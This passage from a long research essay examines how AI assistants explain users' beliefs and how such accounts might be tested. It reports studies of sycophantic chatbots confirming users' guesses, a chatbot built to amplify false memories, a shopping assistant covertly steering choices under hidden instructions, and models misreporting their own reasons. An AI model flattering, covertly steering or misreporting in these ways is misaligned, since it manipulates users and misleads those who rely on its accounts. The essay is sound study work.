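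Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference, so people may be accepting some distortion in return for better writing. This is plausible, but a general warning doesn't show people which sentence goes too far. A writer could believe that AI exaggerates other people's opinions and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph in front of them.

### Five ways to arrive at "yes, that's me"

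Karin could agree with the assistant for any of these reasons, and her agreement would mean something different in each case.

| Why she agrees | What it might look like | What her agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | She reads the part about waste and skims the sentence about her family | Nothing about the claim she skimmed |
| Vagueness | Distrust of companies fits her, as it fits most people | That the claim is true of her, but not that it explains her view |
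| Flattery | She likes the idea that she thinks in terms of ten thousand years | That she would like the claim to be true |
| Deference | She assumes that an assistant with a year of notes must have a source | That she trusts the assistant |
| Accepting a trade-off | She thinks the answer overstates her distrust, but it puts her case better than she could | That she finds the answer useful |

Pointing out the sentence about her family would help if she had skimmed it, but not if she believed it because the assistant said so. Making the assistant less flattering would not help if the problem was that its claims were too vague to be wrong. A person can also say "yes" for several of these reasons at once.

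### When people do object

People are more likely to object when they hold a view strongly. In the moral survey, the further someone's answer was from the middle of the scale, the more likely they were to correct the reversal, especially on current issues. But even when people had answered 1 or 9, they missed 31 per cent of the reversals. Part of the effect may come from the method, because reversing a 9 moves the answer eight points, while reversing a 6 moves it only two.

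How strongly people feel about a particular statement seems to matter more than how opinionated they are. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at catching reversals. Politically active people caught more reversals when the statements were about current issues than when they were about abstract principles.

People also notice false accounts more easily when the differences are clear or the errors are concrete. Grassi and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on how easily people could tell two pictures apart. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. One of the fortune-telling users lost respect for the chatbot when it got her age wrong, and the ChatGPT user objected as soon as a response included a specific claim about colleagues.

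Johansson and colleagues found that people became suspicious after catching a first swap, and ran a separate analysis that left out everything after it. An accurate opening in an assistant's answer may have the opposite effect. If Karin recognises her own words from March in the first sentence, she may read the next two less critically.

She would almost certainly object if the assistant told her she favoured nuclear power. She might also object to the sentence about her family, if she remembers that her parents never discussed the subject. But she has no firm view about what caused her opinion, so a wrong explanation of the cause wouldn't contradict anything definite she believes.

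People can also reject explanations that are true. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* describes an experiment by Pronin, Lin and Ross in which pairs of people took a test of "social intelligence". The experimenters told one person in each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those told they had scored above average thought better of the test. The experimenters then explained that people tend to judge tests in this self-protective way, and participants were more willing to believe this of the other person than of themselves. Similarly, if the assistant correctly guessed that a film had frightened Karin into her opinion, she might well reject the explanation and say she was worried about the waste.

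## How hearing an explanation changes the belief

Even if Karin sees nothing wrong with the assistant's answer, reading it may change her opinion of nuclear power a little, because an explanation of a belief can also be an argument for or against that belief.

Suppose an assistant tells Karin that she is against nuclear power because nobody knows where to put the waste. This reminds her of a good argument, and she may come away more firmly opposed. If the assistant says instead that she is against it because her parents were, she hears no argument for her view, and it sounds like a habit she never examined, so she may come away less sure. Both explanations could be true of her, but an assistant that offers only one pushes her in one direction, even if nobody intended it to.

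Whether an explanation strengthens or weakens a belief probably depends on whether it makes the belief look well founded. It doesn't depend strictly on whether the explanation gives a reason or a cause. "You grew up beside a reactor and saw how often it broke down" gives a cause, but it makes Karin sound well informed. "A man on television said so" might have been her reason, but it's an embarrassing one.

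### When a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) first considers his belief that Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his grounds for it, so learning that it caused the belief gives him no reason to doubt the belief.

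People who say "you just believe that because your parents did" are pointing to a cause that seems unrelated to whether the belief is true. The usual reply is that they are committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by its origin. Reactors could be dangerous even if Karin's parents had silly reasons for distrusting nuclear power.

This defence is correct about truth, but a belief's origin can still affect whether someone is justified in holding it. A woman who discovers that her kitchen thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees for a week loses her reason for thinking the kitchen is at 20, although the reading may still be right. Similarly, if Karin would have absorbed her parents' opinion whatever the facts about reactors were, the mere fact that she has always felt this way is no evidence that the opinion is true.

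But unlike the woman with the thermometer, Karin has arguments she can examine now. Whether the argument about waste is good doesn't depend on who first told her about it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a harder case from his own life. He studied at Oxford, where philosophers generally accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, generally learned to reject it. Cohen realised that if he had gone to Harvard, as he could have, he would probably have rejected it too. He could still go through the arguments for the distinction and find them convincing. But with a Harvard education he would have found the opposite arguments convincing, so his education seemed to have shaped his sense of what a good argument was.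 He thought the same problem arose for political and religious convictions that people get from their upbringing.

White doubts that the life story is what makes such cases troubling. Cohen had reason to reconsider his belief in the distinction because able philosophers at Harvard rejected it, and he would have had that reason even if he had never thought of studying there. White's point seems mostly right for Karin, who already knows that many well-informed people favour nuclear power. An account of her childhood would add something if it showed that her judgement about nuclear power was skewed, for example because an early fright makes every argument against reactors sound better to her than it is.

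The account also has to be credible. The assistant has no evidence about Karin's family, so its remark gives her no good reason to be less sure of her view. A correct account of the film would deserve more attention, though how much depends on how accurate the film is. She can learn nothing about reactors from an invented disaster with impossible physics, but she might learn a lot from a careful reconstruction of a real accident.

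Upbringing can influence support for nuclear power as well as opposition to it. An assistant that explained opposition by upbringing and support by evidence would favour one side, even if all its statements were true. Researchers can test whether assistants explain agreeable and disagreeable views in the same way.

### Swapped answers and later opinions

Philosophers can work out when an explanation of why someone holds a belief *should* change that belief. Psychologists have studied how people actually respond, but mostly by giving them false information about what they believe rather than why they believe it.

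Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, stopped people in two Swedish cities near the end of the 2010 general election campaign. People marked how they meant to vote on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other. They then rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, including one that Sweden should repeal its decision to shut down nuclear power. For 113 of the 160 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. These people explained several of the answers on it as their own and helped to add up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. Nearly all of them accepted the false total.

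When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side the false total favoured. One in ten of them switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Among the 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not changed, voting intention moved an average of 1.7 millimetres.

Hall and colleagues conclude that up to 48 per cent were willing to consider changing sides, compared with the 10 per cent that Swedish polls had found. But 12 per cent were undecided before and after the experiment, so only about a third changed category. The researchers measured the change within minutes and then revealed the trick, so nobody knows whether any votes changed. About half of those who held firm mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before, which suggests that knowing other things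 about their own views helps people resist the change.

The effect on voting intentions may depend on the country or the election. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* swapped people's answers in Argentina and found no change in their voting intentions. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

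Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the changes last. On a tablet, 140 people recruited at a Swedish university rated 12 political proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, after the software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read these answers out and confirmed them, while the other half also explained why they held each opinion. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 232 more people.

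The table gives the approximate movement towards the false answer when people had accepted it, with the two experiments combined.

| What people did with the false answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Confirmed it and explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

After a week, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original opinion. The figures were 12 and 17 per cent for answers the software hadn't changed.

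This is good evidence that a false record can have lasting effects, but the table makes them look bigger than they are. It leaves out the swaps that people corrected, and people who accepted a false answer had been less confident in their original one. When all the swaps are included, after a few minutes opinions had moved about 12 or 13 points further for swapped answers than for untouched ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 or 7 points.

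The finding that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect is less certain, for a similar reason. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the swaps, so those who still accepted one may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across all the swaps, explaining made no statistically reliable difference, and people who talked longer about a false answer they had accepted did not change their opinions more.

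Correcting a false answer didn't always cancel its effect. In the second experiment, people who spent longer on a swap before correcting it tended to move further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these people had begun arguing for the false answer before realising it was wrong, though people who were unsure from the start would also take longer. Karin might similarly spend a minute thinking of ways her family could have influenced her, then remember that they never discussed the subject.

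According to Strandberg and colleagues, we partly work out our own attitudes from what we believe we have said or done. A participant in these experiments who vaguely remembers giving one answer but sees another on the form has two pieces of evidence, and it is reasonable to settle somewhere between them. An assistant's notes about Karin could affect her in the same way. If she reads that cost is one of her main objections, she may infer that she must have said so.

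It seems to matter whether people think the false opinion is their own. In a Russian article on how confabulated reasons for a choice affect memory, Gershkovich, Tikhonov and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate women's IQs from photographs and later to justify the estimates, half of which the researchers had reversed. Some participants believed the estimates they were justifying were their own, and others believed they were a partner's. When everyone tried to recall their original estimates, only those who had taken the reversed ones for their own misremembered them in the reversed direction. Having argued for an estimate or seen it recently wasn't enough. "You worry about the waste" may therefore affect Karin more than "many people worry about the waste", although guesses about strangers' IQs are much easier to forget than a political conviction.

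### False memories

An assistant that invents a cause for Karin's belief also tells her something false about her past. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* reports the closest experiment, in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that they had become ill as children after eating egg salad. A significant minority came to believe this after initially denying it. They then intended to avoid egg salad, and they ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches both shortly afterwards and four months later.

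The suggestion gave people a past that would make sense of a dislike they didn't already have, and some of them then acted as if they had it. Similarly, a story about growing up in a family that distrusted reactors could strengthen Karin's view if she took her family's distrust as evidence, or weaken it if she decided she had only been copying her parents.

Chatbots can also create false memories. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of them questions, several of which presupposed false details. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a survey. A week later, those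 who used the language-model chatbot still had about as many false memories.

The researchers had set up this chatbot to confirm and elaborate on wrong answers, so the experiment shows the effect an agreeable interviewer can have but doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants behave this way. It also concerned a stranger's crime, whereas Karin would be checking a claim against memories of her own childhood. She has far more of those, but they are thirty years old.

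### Chatbots that start from people's own reasons

Researchers who study AI persuasion often start by asking people why they believe something. The best-known example is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. The researchers gave these descriptions to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk each person out of the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later.

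Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments on elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). The chatbot again received participants' written reasons and argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

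Both teams had chatbots respond to the reasons people gave for their beliefs. A chatbot that knows which piece of evidence matters to someone can address it directly, whether or not that evidence originally produced the belief. The large drop in conspiracy beliefs suggests that the reasons people gave helped support their beliefs, since rebutting reasons that played no part should have changed little. But the chatbots also introduced facts that people hadn't mentioned, and those could have caused the drop.

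In 2024 Marco Meyer and colleagues tested another chatbot, an AI "street epistemologist", on people who believed conspiracy theories. Street epistemology means talking to people about how they reached a belief and how sure they should be, without arguing about whether it is true. People were less convinced after talking to it, but so were people who had reflected on their belief without the chatbot. Some of the effect may therefore come from just thinking about one's reasons, so a user who asks an assistant "why do I believe this?" might become less certain whatever it replies.

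These studies don't separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of the attention, politeness, arguments and facts that the chatbots also gave people. None of the researchers gave some people an accurate account of where their belief came from and others an inaccurate one while keeping the arguments the same. We therefore don't know whether a true account changes beliefs more than a false one, or whether telling someone "your parents thought so" weakens their belief by itself.

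### When the assistant adopts the user's theory

Karin might include her own theory in the question and ask, "I think I'm against nuclear power because of the waste. Is that right?" An agreeable assistant would then look for things she has written that support that theory.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically why this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Suppose a person has seen some evidence d₀, and p(h | d₀) is how probable each hypothesis h seems to her given that evidence. She tells the assistant her current favourite, h*. An unbiased assistant would ignore h* and give her a new piece of evidence d₁ that reflects how things really are. A sycophantic one gives her evidence that fits h*. Not knowing this, she updates in the normal way,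 where ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

If many people do this, each starting from a hypothesis picked according to how probable it seemed, their average belief afterwards is still p(h | d₀), so as a group they have learned nothing. But each person keeps receiving evidence that fits their own hypothesis and becomes more and more certain of it.

Suppose Karin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her opposition rests on the waste and a 40 per cent chance that it rests on fear. The assistant quotes a message that would be three times as likely if waste were the explanation as if fear were. This raises her odds on waste from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, or 82 per cent. A second message of the same kind raises them to 93 per cent. But the assistant would have quoted messages about fear if she had suggested fear instead, so the quotations give her no reason to be more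 confident, even if they are all genuine.

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from a chatbot, GPT-5.1. The first example was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people gave their best guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. The table leaves out a fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking.

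| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences that fitted the real rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions affected people much like one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. People became slightly more confident, and hardly any found the rule. Deliberately contradicting people's guesses helped less than giving them random examples.

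The researchers acknowledge that a number puzzle has low stakes and that people may respond differently when the subject is a deeply held belief. A wrong answer to Karin's question would also be harder to disprove. In the puzzle, a single example such as 2-8-14 is enough to show that "numbers that go up by two" is wrong, but no single message could show Karin so clearly that waste isn't what sustains her view.

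Talking to an assistant may also change how people see themselves more broadly. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), people rated their own personality before and after chatting with GPT-4o, which had also filled in a personality questionnaire. After conversations about personal topics, their self-descriptions had moved closer to GPT-4o's answers, and so closer to one another's. The shifts were larger after longer conversations.

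All the participants talked to a chatbot with the same default personality, which makes the result hard to interpret. Language models tend to describe themselves as friendly and conscientious, and a pleasant conversation about oneself might make anyone feel friendlier. Comparing chatbots with different personalities would show whether people were moving towards the personality of the chatbot they had talked to. If they were, an assistant that had talked with Karin for a year could have helped shape the character it uses to explain her opinions.

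### When the assistant is one of the causes

An assistant can affect a choice and then explain that choice without mentioning its own part in it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom chose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They first spent up to ten minutes asking a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about the books. The assistant had hidden instructions to steer half of them towards one novel and half towards the other. It had to do so subtly and without lying, by playing up the strengths of the book it was promoting and playing down its weaknesses.

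The share of people choosing a given novel was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant steered them towards it than when it steered them towards the other. Werner and colleagues infer that roughly one person in three would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other novel. When asked afterwards, 39 per cent didn't think the assistant had been trying to influence them. The steering also worked on those who noticed it, nearly all of whom could say which book the assistant had favoured.

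The researchers made steering easy by picking two similar books by the same author, so that few people would have a strong preference, and by not requiring anyone to spend money. The result is therefore no reason to expect a ten-minute chat to change a third of people's opinions about nuclear power. It is more surprising that so many participants failed to notice the steering, because they had been told that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

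Werner and colleagues didn't ask people to explain their choices. But someone who picked *Kafka on the Shore* would probably have mentioned the plot or the talking cats, and that could well have been her reason. On the counterfactual definition, the hidden instruction was also a cause of her choice if she would have picked *Norwegian Wood* without it. If she had asked the assistant why she preferred *Kafka*, it could have repeated what she had said about the plot. It had to keep the exact wording of its instructions confidential, so it would have had difficulty giving the full explanation even though the instructions were in the text it was reading.

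Most influence of this kind happens without a hidden instruction. Karin has talked to her assistant for a year, and it may have answered her questions about spent fuel with more detail on the dangers than on the ways of storing it. It may also have been the first to point out that no company has lasted ten thousand years. If so, when she asks why she is against nuclear power, an accurate explanation would have to mention the assistant's own earlier answers. But Karin may not recognize them as the source, and the assistant's notes about her may not record it.

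## How to test an account when the true cause is known

In a known-cause test, researchers set or measure an influence on people's opinions, then ask an assistant to explain those opinions. They can check the assistant's account against the known influence, without relying on what anyone believes about their own mind. The test has to use people other than Karin, because nobody can find out what she would think of nuclear power if she had never seen the film, or had never asked the assistant about spent fuel.

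Only some of the tests in the table set a cause. The others set something else that an account depends on, such as what the user wrote or which side they took, so they can show that an account is false but not what the true cause is.

| Test | What the researchers know | Run on assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Check every "you said" against the transcript | What the user wrote | Yes, on stored notes and in simulated conversations |
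| Ask how much each feature counted in a series of choices | The weights that best fit the choices | On models' own choices; for users, a proposal |
| Randomise an influence and see whether accounts name it | Who received it and how much it changed opinion overall | On models' own reasoning; for users, a proposal |
| Plant a swapped opinion | The user's real opinion | On models' own choices; for users, a proposal |
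| Use the account to predict answers to new questions | The person's actual answers | On models' own answers; for users, a proposal |
| Compare ratings of one's own account and a stranger's | Whose account it is | Proposal |
| Reverse the opinion and keep the evidence | That nothing else differs | Proposal |

### Checking quotations

To check an assistant's account of what a user told it, a marker first has to split the account into separate claims. *FECT* (2025), which deals with AI interpretations of calls to contact centres, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was what annoyed them. A transcript might support the first three but contain no evidence about the fourth. The assistant's sentence about Karin's family splits into three claims: one about what her family thought, one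 that she formed her view early, and one that she got it from them.

*FECT* also describes a model that was asked what a customer had called about, although the recording contained only a voicemail message. The model answered that the call was about the management system. The question assumed that there was a topic, just as Karin's question assumes that the assistant can find a cause.

Dash and colleagues' check of stored ChatGPT notes was a test of this kind. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on live answers from eight assistants, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Another model played a user who described a problem and pressed for a particular response over five messages. One rule required the assistant not to invent, exaggerate, misattribute or dismiss anything in the user's account of their experience. In 110 conversations designed to test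 how assistants respond to what users share, an AI judge found that the assistants broke this rule 2 per cent of the time on average. When they were told to put accuracy first, they broke it 15 per cent of the time.

Much of the increase may come from assistants dismissing users' experiences rather than inventing them. The rule covers both, and the request for accuracy also made assistants colder. It would be strange if that request made them invent more. So neither figure measures how often assistants invent quotations. The simulated users had also said everything in one short conversation, whereas Karin's assistant depends on notes from a whole year.

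When a quotation turns out to be wrong, researchers can look for the step that failed. *HaluMem* (2025) tests memory systems separately on extracting a note, updating it and answering a question from it. If the assistant wrongly says that cost is Karin's main objection, the note may have been wrong from the start, or the assistant may have misread a correct one. Finding out which happened requires notes that point back to their sources. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents record their evidence, a checker who has only the memory can read its content but can't inspect what it was based on.

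The transcript is a more reliable record of who said something than the assistant's answer. Ranjan and colleagues told their six models after each answer whether they had correctly identified the source of a word. With this feedback, the models' accuracy rose from 38 to 57 per cent on their own words but fell from 76 to about 57 per cent on the researchers' words. On average, the models became more likely to attribute words to themselves but no better at telling the two sources apart.

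An assistant can pass this test and still be wrong about Karin's thinking. It would pass if it cited her remark about waste, because that remark is in her March message.

### Asking for the weights behind a choice

Morris and colleagues worked out how much people cared about each feature of a home by fitting weights to 100 choices from each person. The same experiment could test AI assistants. An assistant would talk to someone about what they want in a home, without seeing their choices, and then report a weight for each feature. The researchers would compare these weights with the fitted ones. An assistant that saw the choices could run the same statistical fit as the researchers, which would explain the choices very well but wouldn't test how well the assistant explains people it has only talked to.

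Researchers have run this kind of test on models' accounts of their own choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One was Macbeth, who was looking for a flat and had randomly generated weights for ceiling height and four other features. The training examples included his choices but never the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature, the answers correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to the models' choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

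The random weights make this a good test because no one could guess from common sense that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Real people's weights are much easier to guess. An assistant could do quite well by saying that everyone cares about price and size, so researchers would have to check whether the weights it attributes to one person fit that person better than they fit other participants.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can misreport the weights it uses even when they are close to the intended ones. They tested another model at two points in its training. At the earlier point, the weights behind its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An assistant that accurately predicts what someone will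 choose may likewise explain the choice incorrectly.

The result of a test also depends on how researchers score the answers. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the feature that mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones, but the feature it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of these mismatches involved near-ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two features were closest, the named feature was wrong 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one feature stood out most. Comparing the weights of all the features would be fairer than failing an account for naming the second of two almost equal ones.

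Freedman and Toni also tested cases where the model named a different feature from the one the statistical fit identified, by removing a feature from the description and asking again. Removing the feature identified by the fit changed the choice in 59 per cent of 314 such cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. Researchers could do the same with people, for example by leaving out the kitchen ratings and seeing whether someone still prefers the same home.

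This covers only the features on the list. If the order of the homes on the page influenced a person, no set of weights for size and kitchens would show it.

### Randomising an influence

To test an assistant on causes that nobody has listed, researchers can introduce one themselves. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and show a random half of them an article in favour of building a new reactor. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who saw the article support the reactor, compared with 45 per cent of those who didn't. The assistant then explains to the supporters who read it why they support the reactor. (These numbers are invented.)

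The article made the difference for a supporter if that person would not have supported the reactor without it. To work out how many such supporters there are, we can consider 100 typical participants. If they all read the article, 60 would support the reactor, including those who would support it either way and those the article wins over. If none of them read it, 45 would support the reactor, including those who would support it either way and those the article would put off. Because participants were assigned at random to read the article or not, both figures describe the same mix of people. The article therefore wins over 15 more people than it puts off.

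If it puts nobody off, it wins over exactly 15. It therefore made the difference for 15 of the 60 supporters who read it:

(0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

But the article might put some people off, for example by mentioning that the reactor would be near their homes. For each person it puts off, it must win over one more to produce the same totals. It can put off at most 40 people, because only 40 in 100 oppose the reactor after reading. If it puts off all 40, it must win over 55, which is 92 per cent of the 60 who support the reactor after reading.

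| What people would think | If the article puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Support the reactor either way | 45 | 5 |
| Support it only after reading | 15 | 55 |
| Support it only without reading | 0 | 40 |
| Oppose it either way | 40 | 0 |
| Supporters who read it and would otherwise have opposed it | 15 of 60 (25%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |

The survey results would be identical in both cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ is support among those who saw the article, p₀ is support among those who didn't, and p₁ is the larger, the share lies between

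(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁,

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Without further assumptions, these data can't narrow the range. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its frequency, since it is then more likely than not that the exposure made the difference in a given case. By that standard, an assistant could tell an individual reader "the article convinced you" if support had risen from 25 to 60 per cent, but the rise from 45 to 60 doesn't justify it.

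The upper end of the range is far-fetched, because the article would have to change nearly everybody's mind in one direction or the other. Researchers could narrow the range by asking people their opinions shortly before half of them read the article. If hardly anyone in the other half changes sides in the meantime, most readers who switch from support to opposition probably do so because of the article. But people may stick to an answer they have just given.

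### Scoring accounts without knowing who was persuaded

Even if the article puts nobody off, the researchers can't tell which 15 of the 60 supporters it won over. Smith and Miller raised the same problem with Nisbett and Wilson's evidence in 1978, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recall in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A group effect can show how well an assistant does on average, but not whether it was right about a particular person.

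The Brier score makes this possible. The assistant states how probable it is that the article made the difference for a person, from 0 to 1. The score is the squared gap between that number and the truth, which is 1 if the article made the difference and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the truth is 1 for 25 per cent of supporters, the expected scores of three simple strategies are:

- Always saying 25 per cent: 0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875
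- Always saying "never the article": 0.25 × (1 − 0)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0)² = 0.25
- Always saying "it was the article": 0.25 × (1 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0 − 1)² = 0.75

These sums use only the share of supporters whom the article won over. The researchers never need to know who they are.

An assistant that knows something about individuals can do better than 0.1875. Suppose it divides the participants into two equal groups before anyone reads the article. It predicts that, of the readers who end up supporting the reactor, half in the first group and none in the second will do so because of the article. Support in the first group is then 60 per cent with the article and 30 per cent without it, while support in the second is 60 per cent either way. Both predictions are correct, and the assistant's average score is 0.125. It still can't identify which readers in the first group changed their minds, but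 it has correctly distinguished people who were open to the article from people who weren't.

The assistant has to make these predictions before the reading, for both readers and non-readers. If it sorted people by what they said after reading, the researchers wouldn't know which non-readers to compare them with.

An assistant that answers "never the article" scores almost as well as one that answers "25 per cent", because "never" is right three times out of four. So when an influence is weak, an assistant loses little by ignoring it. A better test would use several influences of different strengths, including an article that has no effect, so that an assistant couldn't do well just by naming the last thing the person read.

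The ranking also depends on the assumption that the article put nobody off. If the article had made the difference for 92 per cent of supporters, "it was the article" would score about 0.08 and "25 per cent" would score about 0.52. Researchers who report a single score should therefore state their assumption and how the score would change without that assumption.

Small samples are another problem. Assuming that nobody was put off, the margin of error puts an estimate of 25 per cent between about 19 and 31 per cent with 1,000 people in each half. With 100 in each half, the range is about 5 to 45 per cent, which is too wide to tell a careful assistant from a careless one.

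In everyday use, the assistant often doesn't know whether someone has seen an article. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) deals with this by taking the probability that an influence made the difference for someone exposed to it and multiplying it by the probability that the person was exposed, given the outcome. If 40 per cent of the reactor's supporters had read the article, and it made the difference for 25 per cent of those readers, the probability that it made the difference for a supporter chosen at random would be 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent.

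Researchers have run a simpler version of this test on models' own reasoning. Šekrst and Geld describe how researchers add a misleading hint to a question and find that a model may follow it without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Researchers can then ask the model the same question without the hint, but the test on people needs two groups because a person who has read an article can't return to the state of not having read it.

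The main limit of this test is that it covers only recent influences. An assistant that recognises how an article changed people's opinions this afternoon might still miss the effect of a film they saw thirty years ago, if they have since forgotten it and found better arguments for their belief.

### Planting an opinion the user never held

Researchers can catch errors in an assistant's explanation without knowing what caused a person's opinion. If someone opposes a reactor, any explanation of why they support it must be false. To test for this error, researchers record a participant's real opinion, change the assistant's saved note to the opposite opinion, and ask the assistant, "Why do I think what I think about the reactor?"

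If the participant's messages contain the real opinion, a careful assistant would notice the conflict with the false note and ask about it. If the assistant has only the false note, believing it is an honest mistake. But the note contains only an opinion, so if the assistant adds that the participant trusts engineers or grew up near a power station, it has made that up.

The question to the assistant should be neutral, because assistants often go along with what users say. If the participant asked "Why do I support the reactor?", the assistant might give a wrong account because of the false note or because it was agreeing with the participant. Researchers also need a comparison that is identical except that the note is correct.

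Wu included such a comparison when testing whether models would accept a false statement about which of two answers they had preferred. Models accepted it more readily when their preference had been weak. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 rejected an answer as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as clear and focused after the experimenter calmly said the model had chosen it. Those models were explaining their own choices, and the earlier choice was still in the conversation, whereas an assistant explaining a user's opinion from last year may have only the note.

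Researchers can run the test on donated transcripts so that no participant has to read the false account, because people who accept a false record of their opinions may still lean towards it a week later. However, an assistant that catches every planted opinion has shown only that it checks what people think, and it could still be inventing its explanations of their real opinions.

### Predicting answers to new questions

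A good explanation of someone's opinion should help others predict what that person will say about related matters. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into two measures for models that explain their own answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers generate further questions of this kind, ask people what the explanation implies for each, and compare people's answers with the model's.

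Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions, counting only the questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are:

precision = correct predictions / questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose readers see the account of Karin's opinion and ten questions that she has answered separately. The account implies answers to eight of them, and six of those answers match hers, so its precision is 75 per cent. If the eight questions are all about storing nuclear waste, with an average similarity of 0.8, the account's generality is 0.2. If they also cover chemical dumps and old mines, and their average similarity is 0.3, its generality is 0.7. An account that describes Karin as someone who thinks carefully about risk might imply no answers, so its precision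 could not be measured.

In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered related questions as their explanations implied 77 to 84 per cent of the time, a measure called precision. The questions were factual and had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half right. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said it isn't hard to find pork belly there. Both models are now very old, but the researchers' check on the method still matters. When they made the models argue for an answer they hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure can distinguish a bad explanation from a better one. General explanations were no more precise than narrow ones.

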